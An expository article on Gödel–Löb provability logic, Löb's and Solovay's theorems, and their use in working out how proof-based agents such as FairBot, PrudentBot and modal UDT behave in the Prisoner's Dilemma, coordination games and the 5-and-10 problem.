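# Gödel–Löb provability logic and the behaviour of agents that act on proofs

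## Löb's theorem, the logic GL and its fixed points

Provability logic is a branch of modal logic that studies what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. Its main system, GL, is named after the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb. Logicians worked out its central results in the 1970s, and in the 2010s decision theory researchers began using it to compute how programs behave when they act on proofs about one another.

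In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two programs play the game, and each can read the other's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule. Simulation can't determine which will happen, because two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls such a program FairBot, and its behaviour follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about arithmetic.

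### Proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms give the basic rules of addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction for every property expressible in its language. PA's sentences concern only numbers, but numbers can encode text. For example, Pakhomov (2017), in *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points*, treats a formula as a string of binary digits, puts a 1 in front and reads the result as a binary number. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule of inference, so proofs can also be coded as numbers and checked by mechanical calculation.

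For each sentence φ in the language of PA, there is a sentence □φ in the same language expressing that some number codes a proof of φ in PA. If ⊥ is a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ expresses that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ expresses that it is consistent.

Three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions, carry almost all the arguments that follow:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
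- **Distribution:** PA proves □(φ→ψ)→(□φ→□ψ).
- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □φ→□□φ.

Necessitation holds because a proof is a finite object and PA can verify any finite calculation. Distribution holds because a proof of φ→ψ and a proof of φ can be combined by modus ponens into a proof of ψ. Internal necessitation holds because the argument for necessitation can be carried out inside PA. These three conditions do not yield φ→□φ, which is false whenever φ is a truth that PA does not prove.

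### Löb's theorem

Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that PA, if consistent, does not prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which PA proves H↔□H. Nothing obvious settles the matter. If H has a proof it is true, if it has none it is false, and both possibilities look coherent, much as they do for the two programs. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that H is provable, and the general result now bears his name:

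**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ→φ, then PA proves φ.

PA proves □φ→φ only when φ is already a theorem of PA. This is surprising because everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so one might expect PA to prove □φ→φ for every φ.

The proof needs one self-referential sentence. For any property of sentences expressible in the language of PA, Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that it has that property. Applied to the property "if it is provable, then φ", the lemma gives a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ↔(□ψ→φ). The argument then runs as follows, essentially as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*.

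1. Necessitation and distribution, applied to the equivalence, give □ψ→□(□ψ→φ).
2. Distribution turns this into □ψ→(□□ψ→□φ).
3. Internal necessitation supplies □ψ→□□ψ, so PA proves □ψ→□φ.
4. By hypothesis PA proves □φ→φ, so it proves □ψ→φ.
5. But □ψ→φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ and, by necessitation, □ψ.
6. From □ψ and □ψ→φ, PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem immediately shows that PA proves Henkin's sentence H, since H↔□H implies □H→H. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also follows, by taking φ to be ⊥. The sentence □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves ⊥. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

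One can still add consistency as an axiom. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent. If □ⁿ⊥ stands for ⊥ with n boxes in front, the axiom added to PA+n is ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, and PA+n proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥→φ. The added strength matters for proving that a statement has no proof. Suppose PA proves ¬χ. PA still does not prove ¬□χ, because ¬□χ implies that PA is consistent (an inconsistent PA would prove χ), and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 does prove ¬□χ. This one-step difference matters for programs that check how an opponent treats a third party.

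### The axioms of GL

GL keeps the propositional pattern of these arguments and drops the arithmetic. Its formulas contain letters p, q and so on, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥, the usual connectives, and □. The axioms are

- all propositional tautologies,
- □(A→B)→(□A→□B), and
- Löb's axiom, □(□A→A)→□A.

GL has two rules: from A and A→B infer B, and from A infer □A. Löb's axiom corresponds to the formalized version of Löb's theorem, which PA proves for every sentence. Internal necessitation, □A→□□A, needs no separate axiom. Its derivation uses C as shorthand for A∧□A. Since □C implies □A, GL proves A→(□C→C). Applying the second rule and distributing the box gives □A→□(□C→C). Löb's axiom then gives □A→□C, and □C implies □□A.

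GL's axioms do not include □A→A, which a logic of knowledge normally includes because whatever someone knows is true. Adding this formula to GL produces a contradiction. The necessitation rule turns the instance □⊥→⊥ into □(□⊥→⊥), Löb's axiom then yields □⊥, and □⊥ together with □⊥→⊥ yields ⊥.

### Frames, trees and a decision procedure

A Kripke frame is a set of worlds with a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from which. The formula □A is true at a world w when A is true at every world accessible from w. Löb's axiom holds at every world of a frame, under every assignment of truth values to the propositional letters, exactly when accessibility is transitive and there is no infinite chain of worlds, each accessible from the one before. The second condition implies that no world is accessible from itself, since repeating such a world would give an infinite chain.

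To see why these conditions suffice, suppose □A fails at w. Then A fails at some world accessible from w. If A also fails at a world accessible from that one, we move there and repeat. No chain is infinite, so we eventually reach a world v where A fails but holds at every world accessible from v. So □A is true at v and A is false. Transitivity makes v accessible from w, so □(□A→A) also fails at w, as Löb's axiom requires.

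In 1971 Krister Segerberg, unaware of the link with arithmetic, showed that GL proves every formula that is true throughout all finite trees of this kind. A formula that GL does not prove therefore has a finite counterexample. For example, □p∨□¬p is false at the root of a three-world tree in which p is true at one endpoint and false at the other.

Finite counterexamples make GL decidable. A program can search the trees up to a depth bounded by the formula's length, and if it finds no counterexample, GL proves the formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the formula's length and is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. No program can decide whether PA proves an arbitrary arithmetical sentence. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) reports computer-checked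 proofs, written in Lean 4, of the completeness theorem for finite trees, the undecidability of PA, Löb's theorem and the main results below.

### The fixed point theorem

When a program searches for proofs about its own behaviour, or about an opponent that is reasoning about it, its behaviour can be described by an equation p↔A(p), where p stands for "the program cooperates". Such an equation may have no solution, as with p↔¬p, or many, as with p↔p, which every sentence satisfies. It has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence in GL, when A(p) is modalized in p, meaning that every occurrence of p in A(p) lies inside a □.

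In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that if A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula B, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves B↔A(B). B is called a fixed point of A(p). It is unique up to provable equivalence, meaning that if GL also proves C↔A(C), then GL proves B↔C. For example, the fixed point of □(p→q) is □q, because GL proves □q↔□(□q→q). The harder direction, from right to left, is Löb's axiom.

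Barasz and colleagues extend uniqueness from modal formulas to sentences of arithmetic. If PA proves that each of two sentences satisfies the same modalized equation, then PA proves the two sentences equivalent. The result holds however a program refers to its own code, even if the resulting sentences of PA look nothing like each other or like the fixed point B. A similar theorem covers several simultaneous equations, since one can solve for one letter, substitute the solution into the remaining equations and continue.

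### Calculating level by level

For equations with no letters besides the unknowns, a simple calculation finds the fixed point. It uses a chain of worlds, called levels and numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula □φ is true at level n exactly when φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. Level 0 therefore corresponds to a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA is in fact consistent, but it does not prove its own consistency, so the calculation has to include that situation.

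A modalized formula's value at level n depends only on the values of p at lower levels. One can therefore fill in p from level 0 upwards without ever guessing. For Gödel's equation, p↔¬□p, the result is:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □p | true | false | false | false |
| p, by the equation ¬□p | false | true | true | true |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
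| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |

The rows for p and ¬□⊥ agree at every level, so ¬□⊥ is the fixed point. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is thus equivalent to the consistency of PA. Henkin's equation p↔□p makes p true at level 0 and therefore at every later level, so its fixed point is ⊤, which agrees with Löb's answer.

The same method handles two programs. Suppose the first acts if it can prove that the second acts, and the second acts unless it can prove that the first does, so that p↔□q and q↔¬□p. At level 0 both boxes are true, so p is true and q is false. At level 1, □q is false because q was false at level 0, so p is false. □p is still true because p was true at level 0, so q remains false. At level 2, □p is false and q becomes true. Neither p nor q changes after that. The fixed points are □⊥ for p, true at level 0 only, and ¬□□⊥ for q, true from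 level 2 onwards.

The calculation can stop at level b, where b is the number of different boxed subformulas, because all values are constant from that level on. A boxed formula □C is true at a level only if C is true at all lower levels, so □C can switch from true to false but never back. The values of the boxed subformulas at a level determine the values of all the other subformulas there. If no boxed subformula switches between level n and level n+1, every subformula keeps its value, so none newly fails at level n+1 and no box can switch at level n+2 or later. The steps with a switch must therefore come one after another from the start, and there are at most b of them.

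Every pattern of truth values that is eventually constant corresponds to a closed formula, one without propositional letters. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥∧¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at level n, so a disjunction of such formulas matches any pattern that is true at finitely many levels, and the negation of such a disjunction matches any pattern that is false at finitely many levels.

A single chain can replace all the finite trees because the truth value of a closed formula at a world depends only on the length of the longest path from that world. If that path has n steps, the longest paths from the accessible worlds take every length from 0 to n−1 and no others, so each closed formula has the same value at that world as at level n of the chain. Saitou and Noguchi's checked proofs include this fact. Hence GL proves a closed formula exactly when it is true at every level.

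The value a closed formula settles on is its actual truth value as a statement about the natural numbers. Suppose a closed formula B is true from level n onwards. Then ¬□ⁿ⊥→B is true at every level, so GL proves it, and so does PA. Since PA proves only true sentences, □ⁿ⊥ is false, and B is true. If B is false from some level onwards, the same argument applies to ¬B. So in the example with two programs, the first does not act and the second does.

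The lower levels also determine which theories prove B. If B is true at every level, PA proves it, and if B is true from level n onwards, PA+n proves it. For example, PA+1 proves ¬□⊥, but it takes PA+2 to prove ¬□□⊥. Conversely, if B is false at some level n, PA does not prove it. GL, and hence PA, proves (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥∧¬□ⁿ⊥)→¬B, so if PA proved B, it would also prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥→□ⁿ⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove the false sentence □ⁿ⊥.

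### Solovay's theorem

These calculations rest on the arithmetical soundness of GL, meaning that whatever GL proves holds as a theorem of PA when one reads □ as provability. Soundness follows directly from the derivability conditions and the formalized version of Löb's theorem. Robert Solovay proved the much harder converse in 1976. An arithmetical reading f assigns a sentence of PA to each letter, leaves the connectives alone and turns □A into the sentence that PA proves f(A). Solovay's theorem is then:

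**GL proves A if and only if PA proves f(A) for every arithmetical reading f.**

The proof starts from a formula A that GL does not prove and builds a reading of A that PA does not prove. Segerberg's theorem supplies a finite tree with A false at the root. The proof embeds this tree in arithmetic by giving each world w a sentence F(w), so that PA proves that exactly one of these sentences holds. The sentences must also reproduce accessibility, which means that, under an auxiliary assumption that matches the height of the tree, F(w) is consistent with PA exactly when F(v) holds for some world v from which w is accessible. The reading then replaces each letter with the disjunction of the sentences F(w) for the worlds w where that letter is true.

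The match extends from letters to all formulas by induction on formula length. Because A is false at the root, the conjunction of F(root) and the auxiliary assumption implies ¬f(A). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that this conjunction is consistent with PA, so PA does not prove f(A).

Solovay built his sentences with the diagonal lemma, and Pakhomov found a way to write them out explicitly. One of his examples uses the formula ◇v→(◇u→◇(v∧u)), where ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A and means that A is consistent with PA. GL does not prove this formula, since v and u may hold at different endpoints of a tree. Let v be the sentence that PA proves 0 = 1 and that the smallest number x coding such a proof has an even value of log\*(x), where log\*(x) is the number of times one can apply the function 2ʸ, starting from y = 0, without exceeding x. Let u be the same sentence with "odd" in place of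 "even". PA refutes neither sentence, but the two contradict each other, so the arithmetical reading of the formula is false.

Soundness and the calculation by levels are enough to compute what two particular programs do, because the programs' actions correspond to closed formulas. By Solovay's theorem, GL proves every propositional principle about provability that holds in PA for all sentences, so no further axiom would improve reasoning of this type.

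Besides PA, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, GL is the provability logic of any theory that has induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers, proves that 2ˣ exists for every x, and proves no false claim that some number satisfies such a formula. But the restriction to propositional formulas is essential. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that if the modal language has quantifiers, no reasonable list of axioms generates all the principles that PA proves about its own provability. The method therefore covers programs whose rules combine finitely many provability claims about particular actions, but not programs whose rules quantify over all possible opponents.

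## Programs that cooperate by proof: FairBot and PrudentBot

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting, without seeing the other's choice. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
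| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 0. In another version of the game, each player instead submits a program that can read the other program's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different one.

Two copies of DefectBot, which defects against everyone, form a program equilibrium. J. V. Howard (1988), R. Preston McAfee and Tennenholtz each described a better equilibrium, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Each player then earns 2, and a player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 0.

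CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Arbital's *Modal combat* points out that adding a comment to one copy's code ends cooperation, even though the program still runs the same way. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

### FairBot

FairBot looks at what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. If X(Y) is the sentence "X cooperates with Y", FairBot's rule of cooperating only on a proof of the opponent's cooperation becomes:

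FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)

PA proves only true sentences, so FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues give his proof in a form that covers two separately written FairBots. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first.

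1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □A→B and □B→A.
2. Therefore PA proves (□A∧□B)→(A∧B).
3. A proof of A∧B yields a proof of each part, so PA proves □(A∧B)→(□A∧□B).
4. Combining these, PA proves □(A∧B)→(A∧B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A∧B.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and code proofs as numbers differently. They can even search for proofs in different theories, as long as both prove everything PA proves. One FairBot could use PA+1 and the other PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, and they would still cooperate, although their axioms contradict each other.

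Mutual defection, which also seemed consistent, cannot happen. FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and the argument above shows that such a proof exists. The calculation by levels gives the same answer, since both programs cooperate at level 0 and therefore at every later level.

Duclaux and colleagues also study CupodBot, which reverses FairBot's default by cooperating unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, again by Löb's theorem.

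### Modal agents

FairBot belongs to a larger class of programs whose matches GL can settle. Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent of rank k as a program X with a fully modalized formula φ and a finite list of modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank below k, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

X's action depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent treats X and certain simpler agents. Agents of rank 0, which refer to no simpler agents, include FairBot, DefectBot (whose formula is ⊥) and CooperateBot (whose formula is ⊤, so it cooperates with everyone).

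A match between modal agents X and Y gives one equation for X(Y) and one for Y(X). The equations may also mention side matches, such as Y against a simpler agent that X refers to. Each side match replaces an agent with one of lower rank, so one can solve the side matches first. That leaves two modalized equations in two unknowns, which have exactly one solution by the fixed point theorem. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that does this calculation and used it to check their results.

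The outcome of a match therefore depends only on the agents' formulas. A modal agent also treats any two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike. CliqueBot cooperates with itself but defects against a reworded copy, so it is not a modal agent.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, though it could safely defect and earn 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and defend their view with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the role of CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to spread the cold in return for the virus not mutating. They argue that many things can be loosely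 described as unconditional cooperators, and that most of them are not owed cooperation in return. They add that negotiating with the virus might make sense if it could predict its host's behaviour, and that the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma if the host cared about the virus's welfare.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with X if two conditions hold: PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. As a modal formula, this is

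PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥→¬X(DefectBot)).

PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot. It is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

The matches against the constant programs need only substitution. Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula is □⊥, and PrudentBot's is □⊥∧□(¬□⊥→⊤), which also reduces to □⊥. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first condition is always true and its second is □(¬□⊥→⊥), which reduces to □□⊥.

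When PrudentBot meets FairBot, PrudentBot's second condition concerns FairBot's match with DefectBot. FairBot's formula in that match is □⊥, so the condition becomes □(¬□⊥→¬□⊥), which is true at every level. The remaining equations are p↔□q for PrudentBot and q↔□p for FairBot, the same as for two FairBots. PrudentBot's formula against DefectBot is also □⊥, so when two PrudentBots meet, the second condition is again true at every level and only p↔□p remains.

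| Match | First program cooperates if | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | cooperates | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | cooperates | defects | defects |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | ⊤ | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | ⊤ | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
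| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

The last column shows what the programs actually do. PrudentBot therefore earns 3 against CooperateBot, where FairBot earns 2, and does as well as FairBot in the other matches.

The second condition has to use PA+1 because an opponent that searches for proofs defects against DefectBot only when its search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails, although PA+1 can. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, its formula against DefectBot would still be □⊥, so in a match with its copy the second condition would be □¬□⊥. By the formalized version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this is equivalent to □⊥. The equation for the match becomes p↔□p∧□⊥, so p is true at level 0 and false from level 1 onwards, and the two copies defect. The same change would end cooperation with FairBot.

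PrudentBot can also run its second check in a theory stronger than PA+1. Barasz and colleagues note that this lets it cooperate with more agents without making it exploitable. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* gives an example, a rank-0 agent that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation (□□ in place of FairBot's □). This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. It cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥ holds. PA+1 cannot refute □□⊥, so PrudentBot cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot, and therefore defects against it. If PrudentBot ran its second check in PA+2, the two would cooperate.

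In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander calls PrudentBot's form, with its reference to DefectBot, weird and the results disappointing. PrudentBot's choice should depend on whether the opponent would defect if PrudentBot did, and how the opponent treats DefectBot is only indirect evidence of that. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author tried a more direct test. The proposed program cooperates exactly when PA proves both that the opponent cooperates if PA proves that the program cooperates, and that the opponent defects if PA proves that the program defects. Writing A for the program's cooperation and B for the opponent's, this is A↔□((□A→B)∧(□¬A→¬B)). Against FairBot, B is □A, so the first part is trivial and the second is equivalent to PA not proving both A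 and ¬A. The program therefore cooperates with FairBot only if PA proves its own consistency, which it doesn't. The post's author judged this flaw fatal.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

Barasz and colleagues prove that any rank-0 modal agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. An agent this simple, with no reference to DefectBot, therefore cannot match PrudentBot, which achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

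Let X be an agent whose action depends only on its opponent's action towards it, as given by a formula φ, and suppose FairBot cooperates with X. FairBot cooperates only on a proof, so PA proves X(FairBot) and, by necessitation, □X(FairBot). FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □X(FairBot) holds, so PA can replace FairBot's action in φ by ⊤, which makes X(FairBot) equivalent to φ(⊤). X(CooperateBot) is also equivalent to φ(⊤), because CooperateBot always cooperates. PA therefore proves X(CooperateBot) as well, and X cannot distinguish a FairBot that provably cooperates with it from CooperateBot. PrudentBot can distinguish them because it also checks how its opponent acts towards DefectBot, with which CooperateBot cooperates and FairBot does not.

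### Obstacles to a best modal agent

No program does as well as possible against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that reads source code and cooperates with everyone except X. Modal agents cannot single out code in this way, but Barasz and colleagues describe three agents that still keep PrudentBot from being the best modal agent.

TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot but not with any unexploitable program, because an unexploitable program defects against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can do at least as well as every other against all opponents unless they all behave identically.

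JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot. But FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two always act alike, and no modal agent can treat them differently. A standard based only on matches between modal agents would therefore rank JustBot equal to FairBot, even though only JustBot can be exploited.

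WaitFairBot comes in versions numbered by K:

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥→X(WaitFairBot_K)).

WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at levels 0 to K, and cooperates after that only if its opponent cooperated with it at every lower level from K onwards. Any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot does so at every level from some level n on. Suppose K is at least n. X's move at level K depends only on the lower levels, where WaitFairBot_K defects just as DefectBot does, so X defects. Both then defect at every later level. Every such X therefore ends in mutual defection with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough, and K = 1 is enough for FairBot and PrudentBot. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K, but not with versions that have a larger K.

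These examples do not rule out every useful definition of optimality, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether one exists. They consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. A commenter on Arbital's page is more pessimistic and thinks the evidence is against any deeply useful notion of optimality for modal agents.

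Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even versions of the programs with finite searches might need impossibly long computations. People's ability to read one another only very slightly resembles such an exchange. Governments and corporations may be closer analogues, but Barasz and colleagues do not think the results apply straightforwardly to them either.

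### Games with several acceptable outcomes

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious outcome for FairBots to aim at, but many games have several. Barasz and colleagues observe that in those games, natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot face a coordination or bargaining problem that their proofs do not solve.

Suppose two players want to meet at either the harbour or the station and otherwise stay at home. Each program goes to a place if it can prove that the other goes there, but the first program checks the harbour first and the second checks the station first. The calculation by levels gives:

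| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | harbour | station | home |
| Second program | station | harbour | home |

Both programs stay at home, although either place would have been acceptable to both. If both had checked the harbour first, then by Löb's theorem both would have gone there. The programmers therefore have to agree beforehand on the order in which their programs check the places, which brings back some of the prior arrangement that FairBot was meant to avoid.

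Games of pure conflict cause a different problem, which is that they can lack an equilibrium when players choose modal agents to play for them. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A modal agent's choice stops changing after finitely many levels, so for any finite set of modal agents one can build another that waits for their choices to settle and then beats them all. If a player picks an agent at random, some finite set contains that agent with probability as close to 1 as one likes, so the other player can win almost every time. Each player can do this against any fixed strategy of the other, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist if the agents themselves can randomize.

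With three players, coalitions matter too. The same post describes three pirates dividing ten gold coins, where any division that two of them propose takes effect. Whatever agents they submit, some pair could do better by switching agents and splitting the third pirate's share.

### Payor's lemma and a formalization in Lean

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. His lemma, which has a short proof, states that if PA proves □(□x→x)→x, then PA proves x. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) takes x to mean "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x→x to mean that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's hypothesis is then that the group cooperates if it can verify its own trustworthiness.

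1. x→(□x→x) is a tautology, so necessitation and distribution give □x→□(□x→x).
2. With the hypothesis, this gives □x→x.
3. Necessitation gives □(□x→x).
4. The hypothesis then gives x.

This proof needs neither a specially constructed self-referential sentence nor internal necessitation, both of which the proof of Löb's theorem uses. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to groups of three or more and reports that the argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

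For two players, the lemma suggests a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate, or A↔□(□A→B). Comments on the post show that this program is equivalent to FairBot, which satisfies A↔□B. If PA proves B, it also proves □A→B, so □B implies A. Conversely, A is equivalent to a boxed formula, so A implies □A and □□A. Distributing the box in □(□A→B) gives □□A→□B, so A implies □B.

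Payor's lemma may be more useful when agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that reasoning based on Löb's theorem does not carry over well to uncertain beliefs, because someone can be confident that their belief about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt, though the post does not give a working decision procedure.

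A. M. Berns formalized the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean 4 as part of the 2026 library *Formalized Agent Foundations*. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest precedent for their own formalization, which adds limits on proof length.

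## An agent that chooses by proof: modal updateless decision theory

FairBot and PrudentBot each follow a rule written for one game. A more general program would read a description of its situation, prove what each possible action leads to, and take the action with the best result.

The usual model has two programs, a universe that returns a payoff and an agent inside it. The universe can run the agent to determine what it does, but the agent cannot run the universe, because then neither program would finish. The agent has the source code of both programs and can only search for proofs about them.

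Newcomb's problem fits this model. One box always contains $1,000. A second box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The universe program runs the agent once to fill the second box and once more to compute the payoff. From this code alone, PA proves that taking only the second box gives $1,000,000 and that taking both gives $1,000, so an agent that acts on these proofs takes only the second box.

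Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy for responding to observations as if it had not yet observed anything. In the problems below, the agent has nothing to observe, so a policy is just an action.

### The 5-and-10 problem

The obvious way to build such an agent fails on a trivial choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 or a $10 note and cares only about money. Its payoff is the amount it takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "taking 5 gives x, and taking 10 gives y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

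Surprisingly, the search succeeds. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent finds a proof, given enough time, and takes 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take 10, so the second half is true as well, because an implication with a false antecedent is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so PA proves □P→P.
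5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the agent takes 5.

The universe never returns 0, so "if the agent takes 10 it gets 0" is equivalent to "the agent does not take 10", and P is equivalent to "the agent takes 5". The other sentences that would make the agent take 5 are contradictory. With an unlimited search, the agent therefore takes 5 exactly when PA proves that it takes 5. This is Henkin's sentence again, and the only solution of p↔□p is ⊤, so the agent takes 5.

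The proof of P is valid, and P is true. The choice is bad because the agent treats "if I take 10, I get 0" as information about what would happen if it took 10, when the sentence is true only because the agent does not take 10. Such a proof is called spurious. More thinking does not correct the error, since the agent's own choice makes the sentence true. Demski and Garrabrant point out a related difficulty for agents that use probabilities. If an agent is certain that it will not take 10, the expected payoff given that it takes 10 is 0/0.

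The order in which proofs are searched can also affect which action the agent chooses. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, considers an agent that receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and follows its recommendation if it is valid. By Löb's theorem again, a suitable proof-finding program can make this agent choose the worse action. This could also happen by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before paying out the 10. A genuine proof about that payoff has to follow the calculation, while a spurious proof can ignore it, so a program that looks for short proofs first may find the spurious one. Checking validity does not prevent this, because the spurious proof is also valid.

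### Searching from the best outcome down

An early remedy was the "chicken rule", under which the agent immediately takes any action that PA proves it will not take. Since PA proves only true sentences, it can never prove that this agent will not take a given action. In the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves that taking 10 gives 10. If it also proved that taking 10 gives 0, it would prove that the agent does not take 10. The agent would then take 10, making the theorem false, so PA cannot prove that taking 10 gives 0.

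A later version dispenses with the explicit rule. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, starts with an agent that has one action a and wants one outcome o. It acts if it can prove that acting implies the outcome:

a ↔ □(a→o).

If o is a itself, the fixed point is ⊤, so the agent acts. If o is ¬a, the fixed point is □⊥, which is false, so the agent does not act. The desired outcome o is true in both cases.

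With several actions and outcomes, the procedure, in Fallenstein's formulation, is as follows:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. As soon as PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome occurs", take the action.
4. If no such proof exists for any pair, take a default action.

This is modal UDT. It has no limit on the length of proofs, so running it would require an oracle that determines whether PA proves a given sentence. But we can still use GL to work out what it does. In the discussion of cousin_it's post, Fallenstein proposed general definitions. A modal decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, in which the letters stand for outcomes. Every letter lies inside a □, because the agent can only prove things about the universe. A decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome,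 in which the letters stand for actions. These letters may lie outside boxes, because the universe can run the agent. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. Substituting one list into the other gives modalized equations, so the fixed point theorem guarantees exactly one solution.

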